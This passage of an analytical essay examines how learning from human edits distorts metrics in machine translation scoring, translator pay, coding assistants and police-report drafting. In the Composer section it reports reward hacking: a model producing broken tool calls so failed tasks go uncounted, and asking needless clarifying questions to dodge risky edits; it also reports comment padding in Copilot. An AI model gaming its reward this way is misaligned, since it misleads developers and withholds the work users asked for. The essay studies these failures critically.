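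The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the editing rules, which Przybocki, Sanders and Le (2006) report in *Edit Distance*. Editors had to make the draft mean exactly what the reference meant and be just as understandable. They had to keep any wording that was already acceptable and ignore optional punctuation.

Rules like these have a large effect. Snover and colleagues coached their editors to keep the edit count low, because editors without that incentive tended to take the easiest route, such as copying in the reference, and produced much higher edit rates. They also divided by the length of the original reference instead of the edited text, so that "crafty annotators" could not lower the rate by writing longer sentences.

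An editor who is trying to make few changes may leave mistakes in place. In Language Log's worked example, the reference describes police arresting three employees of a haulage firm on suspicion of dumping chemical waste. After ten edits, the corrected draft has "three officers of a freight industry" arrested for dumping it, which misstates the employees' jobs and omits that they were only suspected.

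GALE's organizers took precautions against this. *Management of Large Annotation Projects Involving Multiple Human Judges* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2008) describes how two independent pairs of editors worked on every draft. The first editor in each pair made as few changes as possible. The second rechecked the meaning, removed unnecessary edits and corrected careless errors. Software flagged batches with unusually high scores and batches with unedited passages, which an editor might have skipped. The editors could look up their expected payment per batch, so they apparently had no financial reason to make more or fewer changes.

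Even so, the score depended heavily on the editing procedure. IBM's newswire translations had an HTER of 21.2% with the first pair of editors and 19.8% with the second. The final figure was 16.5%, because the official score seems to have used, for each sentence, whichever pair's version needed fewer edits. That is more than a fifth lower than the first pair's figure, for the same translations. Taking the lower figure is defensible, since HTER is meant to be the minimum number of edits, but it also favors the pair that overlooked more errors. In the study by Snover and colleagues, a second round of checking raised the average score, because the first editors had tended to err in the machine's favor.

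Roukos also compared two groups of editors on the same 18 Arabic documents. GALE's editors gave the three teams' translations scores of 19% to 21%, while IBM's own editors gave them 33% to 34%. The first-year text target allowed 25%, so on these documents all three teams would have met it with GALE's editors and missed it with IBM's, although the teams' scores differed by less than two points within each group. A shared pool of editors can rank systems fairly, but a fixed pass mark means little unless the editing procedure is also specified.

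### How closely HTER follows meaning

Snover and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between HTER and human ratings of fluency and meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between two human judges was lower, at 0.48. In NIST's trial on Chinese news, edit distance had an average correlation of 0.83 with careful judgments of meaning, higher than two automatic measures had.

In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) criticized the original study for using one language pair and only two systems, one known to be good and the other poor, which can exaggerate a correlation. They repeated the test with nine language pairs, 131 systems, uncoached editors and at least 15 ratings per translation. HTER's correlations with ratings of meaning ranged from 0.54 to 0.78, so it is a reasonable proxy, but it accounts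 for only about 30% to 60% of the variation in the ratings. Both studies measured the correlation on existing systems, so they cannot show whether it would hold for a system optimized to lower HTER.

GALE put less of that pressure on HTER than its targets suggest. An editor needed three to seven minutes per sentence, too long for everyday development, so engineers relied on automatic scores. The translation model that Roukos describes did not optimize any quality score directly. The yearly test did steer effort, however. In the third phase, the BBN-led team met all four Arabic targets but only one of four Chinese ones, and then studied the errors in the documents that had failed, according to its report, *AGILE* (Makhoul, 2010).

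### Paying translators by edit distance

Agencies need a way to price post-editing because drafts vary so much in quality. One option is a flat discount on the usual rate per word, based on productivity tests. In *Wanted fair and simple compensation* (2011), the translation software company MemSource proposed paying according to the edit distance between the draft and the final text. Translators would then earn more for repairing a bad draft, whereas with a flat discount they do the extra work for no extra pay.

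Others in the trade have made a similar case. *Rethinking payments*, an American Translators Association column, calls edit distance "probably the most transparent measurement" of those in use. *Edit distance and translation effort*, from the software vendor wxrks, compares it to paying by the hour but concedes that such schemes can reward or penalize translators' behavior. *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models*, from the industry association GALA, lists several obstacles, including a suspicion that agencies use pay models to trick translators and save money.

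Suppose an agency pays translators 2 cents for each word of the text plus 20 cents for each word they edit. A translator receives a 1,000-word draft with two errors, each fixed by changing one word. Comparing every sentence with the original takes an hour and earns $20.40 if the translator fixes both errors. Skimming the draft takes 15 minutes and earns $20, but finds neither error.

| What the translator does | Time | Words edited | Pay | Pay per hour |
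|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims and changes nothing | 15 min | 0 | $20.00 | $80 |
| Skims and swaps 30 synonyms | 18 min | 30 | $26.00 | $87 |
| Checks carefully and fixes both errors | 60 min | 2 | $20.40 | $20 |

The careful translator earns 40 cents for 45 minutes of extra work, while the one who swaps synonyms earns $6 for three minutes. Like a rule requiring a minimum number of edits, this scheme rewards changes whether or not the text needs them. If the draft had been perfect, the careful translator would have earned nothing extra for checking it, even though the client would have gained a checked translation.

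Any per-word pay has some of these problems. At a flat 5 cents a word, skimming would also earn far more per hour than checking, but the careful translator would get $50 however clean the draft was. Under edit-distance pay, the pay for checking shrinks as drafts improve, when the remaining errors are likely to be the hard ones. A higher base rate would help. If the translator needs $40 an hour, the base has to be at least 4 cents a word to cover a full comparison. Hourly pay removes the reward for both skimming and needless edits, but it rewards slow work.

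If the agency chooses the translation software and pays translators by edit distance, it saves money by choosing software whose drafts get fewer corrections, even when that is because the errors are hard to see. Clients may eventually complain, but many cannot read the original and would struggle to spot the errors themselves.

None of these trade documents measures how often translators skim or pad their edits, so the example shows only a temptation to do so. GALE shows that edit counts depend strongly on what editors are asked to do, which makes it plausible that they also depend on how editors are paid.

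Translators are under growing financial pressure. The 2024 European Language Industry Survey, which 919 freelancers answered, was the first in its series to record an overall fall in both their prices and their workload. Respondents often named low rates and the shift to lower-paid post-editing as sources of stress. In the 2025 survey, fewer than half of the freelancers saw their work as viable in the long term. The surveys do not isolate the effect of edit-distance pay, but falling rates make an hour of careful checking harder to afford under any pay scheme.

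### Improving systems with translators' edits

Some agencies also use the edits to improve their software. In the workshop volume edited by Miller, Specia and colleagues, Ekaterina Stambolieva of the agency euroscript Luxembourg describes how the agency changed its translation system to address problems translators reported, and tracked edit distance across versions. Edit distance correlated with successful improvements, and she concludes that it can be used to assess development automatically. The correlation is good evidence that edit distance tracks the kinds of errors translators notice, but not that it tracks those they regularly miss.

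To test directly for a Goodhart effect, researchers would train a system on translators' edits, then have bilingual judges compare its drafts from before and after training with the original text. The closest experiments used fixed reference translations instead of translators' edits. Systems tuned to lower their word-by-word edit rate against a reference did worse on both meaning and fluency than systems tuned on MEANT, a score that compares who did what to whom. So a target based on meaning can beat one based on edit rate, but these experiments don't show whether training on real post-edits makes translations less accurate.

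Graham and colleagues found a related problem in software that predicts translation quality without a reference translation. The ranking of competing programs changed when they judged the predictions against direct ratings of meaning instead of HTER. A developer choosing such a program to score practice drafts might therefore pick a different one depending on the standard.

### The advantage of having the source

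Translation may still be one of the safer fields for learning from edits, because the translator has the whole source text. A translator who compares the draft with the original can find a missing sentence, and can settle whether "confirmed" should be "denied" without remembering a conversation or examining a patient. A physician reading the referral letter cannot tell from the page that it omits the father's Parkinson's disease.

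Snover and colleagues provide some support for this. Their editors had reference translations on screen beside the draft, and the second round of checking changed only 0.63 words per sentence, almost entirely to fix small slips such as verb agreement. But those editors were working on a research project and spent several minutes on each sentence. At that pace, a translator would finish perhaps 10 to 20 sentences an hour, and few post-editing rates would pay for that much time.

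## Coding assistants: acceptance and retention as rewards

Programmers can test a draft by running it, which translators and physicians can't do. Programmers' reactions are also unusually easy to record. An assistant such as GitHub Copilot shows a suggestion while the programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. The vendor can log every acceptance and later check whether the accepted code is still in the file.

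GitHub has used these records to choose which models to release. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained models on them. (The editor became Grok Build in November 2026; Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026.) Both companies have published accounts of what went wrong.

### Why acceptance rate became the standard measure

Researchers at GitHub compared how people used Copilot with how productive they felt, and found a strong correlation between accepting suggestions often and feeling productive. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of the field, gives this finding as one reason acceptance rate became such a common measure. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) still cites the finding in support of the metric.

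But a programmer's sense of being productive is itself a proxy for productivity, and it reveals little about whether the code is correct. The review also warns that optimizing for acceptance may favor common programming languages and routine tasks, and that relying on acceptance blindly may make a tool seem more useful without helping developers much.

A later survey, *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), has the same ambiguity. Respondents who accepted more lines of code at once tended to report higher productivity, but the researchers did not know how much of that code stayed unmodified. People who accept many lines at once may have an excellent assistant, or they may have stopped reading the code closely.

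Acceptance also depends on the developer and the project. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at ZoomInfo in which developers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to be those shown to developers and in projects with higher past acceptance rates. A vendor's average acceptance rate could therefore rise because its customers changed, with no change to the model.

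In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who accept more of an assistant's suggestions also accept more of its mistakes. They gave 55 students in a first-year programming course an assistant that sometimes made a deliberately unhelpful suggestion, such as decreasing a counter that the student needed to increase. Students who accepted suggestions more often also accepted more of the planted ones, with a correlation of 0.73. This is partly because anyone who accepts everything will accept the mistakes too. The students were also beginners, and experienced programmers may be better at spotting bad suggestions. But in this group a high acceptance rate was a sign of less careful checking and had almost no relation to how many tests the student's finished program passed.

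### From accepted suggestions to retained characters

According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. Its developers then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. A programmer will readily accept a closing bracket or the rest of a variable name, but these save little work.

GitHub therefore also began to optimize for accepted-and-retained characters, a measure of how much suggested text stays in the code. Suppose three versions of an assistant each make 100 suggestions. The first offers 15 characters at a time, the second offers 60, and the third offers the same 60 plus a 40-character comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. Programmers later delete 300 characters of the longer code but keep the comments.

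| Version | Acceptance rate | Characters accepted | Characters retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short suggestions | 40% | 600 | 600 |
| Long suggestions | 25% | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Long suggestions with comments | 25% | 2,500 | 2,200 |

Acceptance rate ranks the short suggestions above the long ones, although the short ones supply half as much lasting code. Scoring by retained characters corrects that ranking but rewards padding, because adding comments to the code nearly doubles the score.

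An early version of GitHub Copilot trained with reinforcement learning produced completions that were too long and had too many comments, which GitHub describes as reward hacking. Its engineers responded by penalizing unnecessary commentary. GitHub describes rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness, but does not say that retained characters were part of that model's reward. The example therefore shows only that rewarding length, even indirectly, can produce padding.

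Retained characters are also a weak measure of correctness. Suppose a 60-character suggestion contains `<` where the program needs `<=`. All 60 characters remain whether the programmer overlooks the mistake or fixes it by adding the missing character. A measure that counts surviving characters gives the same score in both cases, so it would not detect this error even if the programmer caught every mistake.

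GitHub reports that its newer model delivers 20% more accepted-and-retained characters per suggestion and a 12% higher acceptance rate. The two gains together are better evidence of improvement than either alone, because the model did not raise one measure by lowering the other. But suggestions also arrive 35% faster, and some of the gain may come from reaching programmers before they have typed the code themselves.

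GitHub has other evidence about correctness. Before release, it runs the model on coding tasks with automated tests and measures how often the resulting program builds and passes. A separate language model scores the suggestions, and the company's own developers try them in their daily work. These checks don't depend on a user noticing a fault, although automated tests can catch only the faults they were written to catch.

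Codeium, a competing vendor, proposed a different replacement for acceptance rate. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, argued for characters per opportunity, where an opportunity is any action in the editor that could prompt a suggestion:

characters per opportunity = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

The attempt rate is the share of opportunities at which the tool tries to make a suggestion. The feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the programmer in time. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

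The formula addresses a weakness of acceptance rate, which a vendor can raise by withholding suggestions whenever the programmer's next move is hard to predict. Nick estimates that a third of opportunities fall in the middle of a line, where users accept fewer suggestions, and claims that rival tools offer nothing there. The measure also penalizes delay. When Codeium tried a model with 60% more weights, users accepted a larger share of its suggestions, but so many arrived too late that characters per opportunity fell.

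Nick also claims that no one can game the measure, but he is writing as a vendor, in a post that also argues that Codeium leads its rivals. GitHub's experience counts against this claim, since padding each suggestion with comments would raise the number of tokens per acceptance. The formula also counts characters at the moment of acceptance, so code that the programmer deletes a minute later still adds to the score. Codeium tracks later changes through a separate figure, the percentage of new code that came from the assistant, but neither figure depends on whether the code is correct.

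### Cursor Tab and the reward for silence

Cursor Tab predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company used reinforcement learning to make it less distracting. They give a simplified version of the reward, for a model that should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it:

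| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25% and negative when it is below, so a model that maximizes the reward will make a suggestion only in the first case. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another part of the code.

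Each training step requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes one and a half to two hours.

Jackson and colleagues considered a simpler method, a filter that an outside programmer found in Copilot in 2022. A small separate model scored each potential suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The choice between the two methods matters for Goodhart effects because a filter can only withhold suggestions, while training the model can also change what it writes, including in ways that make a mistake harder to spot.

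Suppose users accept a buggy suggestion 60% of the time when they miss the bug and never when they notice it. If they notice it with probability d, the expected reward is 0.6(1 − d) − 0.25, which is positive as long as users catch fewer than about 58% of such bugs. An accepted suggestion with an overlooked bug earns the full 0.75, whereas an overlooked error in the two-draft example only avoided a penalty. A correct but unfamiliar suggestion that users accept only 20% of the time has an expected reward of −0.05, so training favors withholding it.

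Cursor reports that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Those two figures largely describe the same improvement. Suppose users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions. The table compares the old model with the new one and with a hypothetical model whose only change is that, for every 1,000 suggestions the old model makes, it withholds 210 that nobody would have accepted.

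| | Old model | Old model with 210 rejects withheld | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 300 | 303 |
| Not accepted | 700 | 490 | 487 |
| Acceptance rate | 30.0% | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| Total simplified reward | 50 | 102.5 | 105.5 |

Withholding only suggestions that users would have rejected would raise the acceptance rate by 27% without improving any of the suggestions. This figure is the same whatever the starting acceptance rate. The real model may have changed in other ways too, such as by dropping some useful suggestions and improving others, or by making the accepted ones longer. But the published numbers imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions.

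The reduction is still valuable because programmers in this example face 213 fewer unwanted interruptions for every thousand suggestions they saw before, as Cursor intended. The higher acceptance rate adds little to that evidence, and neither figure shows whether the accepted code was correct.

GitHub has published similar figures for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that also predicts the programmer's next change. Each row compares a release with the version it replaced. The last column is the product of the first two changes, a calculation that assumes both are relative changes and that GitHub measures acceptance as a share of suggestions shown.

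| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but the only clear rise in accepted suggestions. In May, GitHub deliberately made the model offer fewer suggestions because developers had complained of too many, so the flat total of accepted suggestions is not a failure. Still, ranking the releases by acceptance rate alone would give the reverse of their ranking by increase in accepted suggestions.

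GitHub's training method also differs from Cursor's. Its reward comes from a large reasoning model that grades each suggested edit for correctness and readability. GitHub uses acceptances to help decide which finished model to release, which selects for acceptance much more weakly than training on it would. Over one summer, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates without finding one good enough to replace the May version.

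### Retraining Composer on live responses

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes requests in ordinary language, reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Companies usually train such agents on simulated tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they also train Composer on real users' responses.

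Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model. Software converts users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The team then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day.

The speed is partly a precaution, since it means nearly all the training data come from the model the team is adjusting. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

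The company compared a retrained version of Composer 1.5 with the existing one by giving each to different users. With the retrained version, edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The company does not report the starting rates or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. If 80% of edits persisted before, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring the figure to about 82%.

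The gains are modest, but they come from real work and point in the same direction. The drop in complaints is useful evidence because a user can leave an edit in place and still object to it. However, both measures improve when users miss a fault, and a faster model may also draw fewer complaints. Cursor's separate tests check correctness, but the published comparison does not include their results.

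#### Two reward hacks

Composer exploited the reward in two ways. One involved tool calls, the instructions through which the model reads a file or runs a command. The team originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. The team fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

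The share of broken calls grew even though training discarded those examples and never rewarded them. This probably happened because training kept lowering the probability of everything else the model tried on hard tasks.

In the other hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wanted some questions, since a request can be ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged Composer from asking more. The team noticed the problem through monitoring, which included a chart of how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilize that rate. They write that it would otherwise have fallen steeply.

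Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question earns more even when the request is clear. Cursor Tab also earns zero for doing nothing, but this produces the intended behavior because users haven't asked Tab for anything, whereas Composer's users are waiting for an answer.

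The hacks also resemble the non-committal legal answers in *Better Call Reward*, since in each case the model avoided a penalty by not attempting the task. Avoidance is relatively easy to detect, because a count of broken calls or a chart of editing rates will show it even if no user complains.

Other habits of this kind appeared in training on simulated tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one model that left long passages of its reasoning in code comments and another that stopped using any tool except the command line. The team monitors training for such behavior and adds rewards to discourage it. This works for habits that someone can recognize and count, but an edit with a hidden bug looks like any other edit, and it raises the measure of persisting edits if the user keeps it.

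### Are real users hard to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users, but also more likely to be caught. A model that hacks its reward in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is better by definition.

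The argument is sound for faults that users notice quickly, such as a broken tool call or a program that crashes on the next run. Real users may also object to problems that the designers of a simulation did not anticipate.

But the argument depends on users finding the fault before the company calculates the reward. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Some faults appear only when a program receives unusual input, runs under heavy load or is attacked, which may be months later. A security hole may never inconvenience the person who accepted the code.

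*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) gives several examples from public projects of errors by coding agents that went unfixed for weeks. In Firecrawl, Devin added a reference to a nonexistent variable called "cache", which would crash the program whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Copilot made a similar mistake in Intel's librealsense that lasted more than three weeks. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database query that could have let an attacker insert their own commands, and the maintainer removed it several weeks later.

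A company that retrained its model every five hours would release about 200 versions in 42 days. Even if the eventual correction entered the training data, the model that made the mistake would have been replaced long before, and each version in between would have learned from users who had left similar mistakes uncorrected.

Liu and colleagues also describe short-lived faults. A maintainer removed an unused variable from one Claude edit the next day, and flawed error handling in another lasted only hours. To measure the general pattern, they ran automated code checkers on 302,600 commits, or saved sets of changes, in which five AI assistants had left explicit traces. They found 484,366 new issues and looked for most of them in the latest version of each project. Of those, 22.7% were still present. The share was about the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less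 than three months old (21.3%).

About 89% of the issues were minor ones of tidiness or ease of maintenance, 6% were errors that could make a program fail, and 5% were potential security problems. AI commits removed slightly more minor issues than they added, but added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed. The researchers' inspection suggests that about one in seven flagged issues was a false alarm. They did not examine human commits, so the figures show that faults last in accepted AI code but not whether they last longer there than in other code.

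#### Retained code can still need more fixes

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compares how long code written by agents and by humans lasts. Xia and Miller followed every line added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and recorded when a later commit changed or deleted it. In raw counts, 75.8% of agents' lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines. After adjusting for the project and file type, they found no significant difference in how long the lines lasted.

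The reasons for the changes differed. Agents' lines received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate than human lines (confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. An automated checker also found about one and a half times as many serious security weaknesses per line in agents' code as in human code.

This is a problem for retention as a measure of quality. The extra bug fixes amount to 13 lines per thousand over six months, while about 242 agent lines per thousand had changed for any reason by the end of the study. A reward based on whether code persists would barely reflect the extra fixes, even if the company waited six months to calculate it.

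The timing partly supports Cursor's argument. Both groups received fixes fastest in the first few weeks, and the gap between them opened early instead of growing over time. Many defects therefore come to light fairly soon, but that means days or weeks after the code enters the project, not the first hour after the agent suggests an edit.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reached a more favorable result in *Will It Survive?*, which tracked 648,959 lines from 215 projects for at least five months. In their main analysis, agent code went longer before being modified than human code in the same projects. They noted that code may survive only because its defects are undiscovered, so they also examined the reasons for later changes. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, a difference too small to suggest that hidden defects were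 surfacing later.

Part of the disagreement is about method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab returned to the question in November 2026 in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They ran 88 versions of the survival analysis and repeated the designs of five earlier studies on their own data. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference in survival within projects. But the finding that agent code needs more corrective work depended on how they classified the purpose of each later commit.

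They also found that keyword rules, which search the programmer's description of a change for words such as "fix", matched human judgment poorly, while language models matched it about as well as two people match each other. That also weakens their earlier conclusion, reached with keyword rules, that agent code showed no sign of late defects. Xia and Miller combined rules with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched a human's in a sample of 100. It is therefore unsettled whether agents' code needs more bug fixes than people's.

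The weakness in Cursor's argument doesn't depend on the answer. Human programmers also write bugs that take weeks to find. For training, it matters whether faults outlast the feedback used to calculate the reward, and Liu and colleagues collected cases in which some do. These studies show that there are hidden faults for training on acceptance or persistence to reward, but none compares a model's code before and after such training, so they cannot show whether it makes those faults more common.

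#### How much the review matters

The risk also varies with how carefully people check the code. Xia and Miller found that the amount of later change to agents' code, relative to human code, rose by about 6% for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review. This is a correlation across projects, and those that skip review may differ in other ways. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that defects from AI last longer and spread further where review is shallow. Its evidence is weaker because the study relied on software to guess which code came from AI.

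Most accepted code is probably free of serious security faults. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 public-project files that programmers had attributed to AI tools, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. More than nine in ten of the files came from ChatGPT, so the study provides little evidence about newer agents. When serious faults are rare, a company can learn a lot from acceptances, but the remaining faults barely show up in the data.

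Accepted code can work correctly and still be harder to build on. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), AI agents usually solved fewer follow-up tasks when they built on code written by an agent than when they built on code written by a person, with declines of up to 13.1%, though GPT-5 did slightly better with agent code on two of the benchmarks. A programmer who accepts code because it works today can't easily tell that the next change will be harder.

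Agents are also starting to take part in the review. In the projects that Xia and Miller studied, agents made nearly half of the later changes to lines that agents had written. If a company rewards a model for code that persists, and the same model often decides whether to revise that code, the model could raise its score by leaving its earlier work alone. No one has reported this happening, but it might not show up in user complaints or edit rates.

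Cursor expects its agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That should help show whether a feature works, but it may not help with faults inside the code, since a user who checks the outcome has less reason to read each line. Half of the tasks in Cursor's own benchmark already require changes of 181 lines or more. Rewards are also harder to interpret in long sessions, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A single score at the end gives little indication of which step deserved it, so for Composer 2.5, Cursor added written feedback on specific parts of a session.

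## Police reports: learning from edits and requiring them

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police departments, sells Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports. Like the makers of coding assistants, Axon treats editing as work to be reduced, and it is teaching Draft One each department's style so that officers have less to change. But it also offers a setting that can require officers to change as much as 40% of the words in every draft, as a sign that someone has read the draft.

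Axon announced Draft One in spring 2024. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Axon employees, reported that 326 agencies were piloting Draft One. *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that use AI for reports.

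### From recording to signature

Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative in the officer's voice. The model isn't given the video, so it can't describe an injury or a weapon that nobody mentions.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the officer's steps:

1. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and arrests, but a department can lift those limits.
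2. The officer chooses a length, from about 200 words to 600–800, and can dictate or type extra details.
3. A preview of the draft appears, and the officer either inserts it into the report or discards it.
4. The officer revises the draft. Bracketed placeholders that begin with "INSERT" mark missing information, such as how the officer measured a driver's speed. The software blocks the report until the officer has dealt with all of them.
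5. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The report then goes to a supervisor, or the officer copies it into the department's own records system.

Kulkarni and colleagues present the placeholders and the signature as safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it.

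Like a translator, an officer has a source to check the draft against. The transcript appears beside the draft, and the recording is usually a click away. However, Axon recently added a permission for watching the footage, which is off by default for newly created user roles. Without it, officers can read transcripts and use Draft One but can't play the video. If the software mistranscribed a street name, the error will appear in both the transcript and the draft, and these officers can catch it only from memory.

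### Edits as evidence of accuracy

In a voluntary program, departments let Axon use their data to improve its products. For one use, called Edit Analysis, a language model compares the draft with the final text and summarizes what the officer changed, and a second pass removes personal details. Axon's *FAQ* on the project describes the benefit as knowing "how accurately Draft One is transcribing reports". No employee reads the reports themselves, and Axon may keep the summaries for up to seven years.

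The summaries sort the officer's additions into groups, such as physical evidence, witness statements and legal details. This should help Axon learn what its drafts tend to leave out, but it is less useful for checking accuracy. In Axon's example, the summary reads "Addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon." A reader can't tell from that line whether the draft described the weapon wrongly or nobody had mentioned it aloud. If the officer doesn't correct a wrong description before signing, there is no edit to summarize.

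Axon applies similar reasoning to Form One, a simpler tool that suggests entries for the boxes on a form. According to Axon's *Detailed Use Case Description* for that product, software compares each suggestion with the officer's final entry and classifies any mismatch as a wrong selection, a hallucination or missed context. It has no category for a wrong suggestion that the officer accepted, so a mistaken license plate that the officer misses counts as a success. In a third project, described in *AI Auto-Tagging Shadow Test & Feedback Loop*, Axon looks for the models and prompts that best match how users label recordings.

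Officers do catch many such errors. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes emails that Forbes obtained from the police department in Lafayette, Indiana, which tested Form One for seven months. Officers complained of wrong names and license plates, and one wrote that a 30-second form now took three minutes. A count of mismatches would have shown this problem.

Axon also trains its speech recognition on officers' corrections. Its *Detailed Use Case Description* for that project describes selecting passages of up to 50 words in which an officer corrected at least one word, then pairing the audio with the corrected text. This trains the model to imitate the corrected text and does not reward it for transcripts that nobody edited. But to protect privacy, the software discards any passage in which it detects a name, address or license plate. The training data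 therefore includes few examples of the kinds of detail that Lafayette's officers found wrong.

### Learning a department's style

Axon's other main use of edits is to change the drafts directly. Officers in the same department tend to make the same changes repeatedly, such as replacing a term or rearranging sections. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* for a feature called Customized Rules explains how Draft One can learn these habits and apply them from the start, "reducing the manual edits needed to finalize a report".

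A language model compares each draft with its final text and writes rules that describe the changes. A second pass merges rules from many reports into broader ones. The software then keeps only rules that appear in more than 60% of the department's pairs of drafts and final texts. It deletes the pairs within six hours and uses the remaining rules to shape future drafts.

Axon says it uses the filter to protect privacy. A suspect's name or address is very unlikely to recur in most of a department's reports, whereas a real convention will. The filter also promotes consistency, since a rule has to reflect the whole department's practice rather than one officer's taste.

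Another good reason not to learn facts from old cases is that a license plate corrected in one report would be wrong for any other car. Jeong and colleagues found that training on clinicians' additions made models less faithful to the record, and the 60% filter should prevent the equivalent mistake in police reports.

But the filter also removes general lessons about accuracy. Imagine that Draft One often attributes one person's words to another. "Check who is speaking" would be a useful rule and would identify nobody. For such a rule to survive, officers would have to correct the error in more than 60% of reports:

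share of drafts with the error × detection probability > 0.6

Even if officers noticed every case, the error would have to affect more than 60% of drafts. The figures below are invented.

| Recurring edit | Drafts that need it | Officers who make it when needed | Share of pairs | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the section on witnesses first | 90% | 95% | 86% | Yes |
| Correct a misheard street name | 40% | 100% | 40% | No |
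| Correct who said what | 30% | 80% | 24% | No |
| Correct who said what, in a much worse tool | 70% | 80% | 56% | No |

Even if a tool confused speakers in 70% of its drafts, which would make it nearly useless, officers' corrections would still fall short of the threshold. This follows from the design, and Axon itself describes the rules as covering only style and formatting. It would become a problem if someone took the resulting drop in editing as a gain in accuracy.

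In a hypothetical 400-word draft, six words are wrong. The officer corrects four of them, misses two and changes 36 other words for style, so the edit rate is 10%. Customized Rules then handles 30 of the style changes in the next draft, which also has six wrong words. The officer now edits only ten words, an edit rate of 2.5%, but again leaves two retained errors, so editing has fallen by three quarters with no change in accuracy.

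This may still be useful. Officers who no longer fix the layout could spend the time on the facts. But they could also read the draft less closely, because it already looks like something their department would write. Axon has published no test of either possibility.

A rule about format can affect content too. If most officers delete the placeholder for the condition of a driver's license, Draft One might learn to omit it. The department would see fewer edits, and officers would lose a reminder to record something the microphone can't pick up. Axon plans to review the rules periodically, and a reviewer might well notice a rule like this.

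### Requiring officers to make changes

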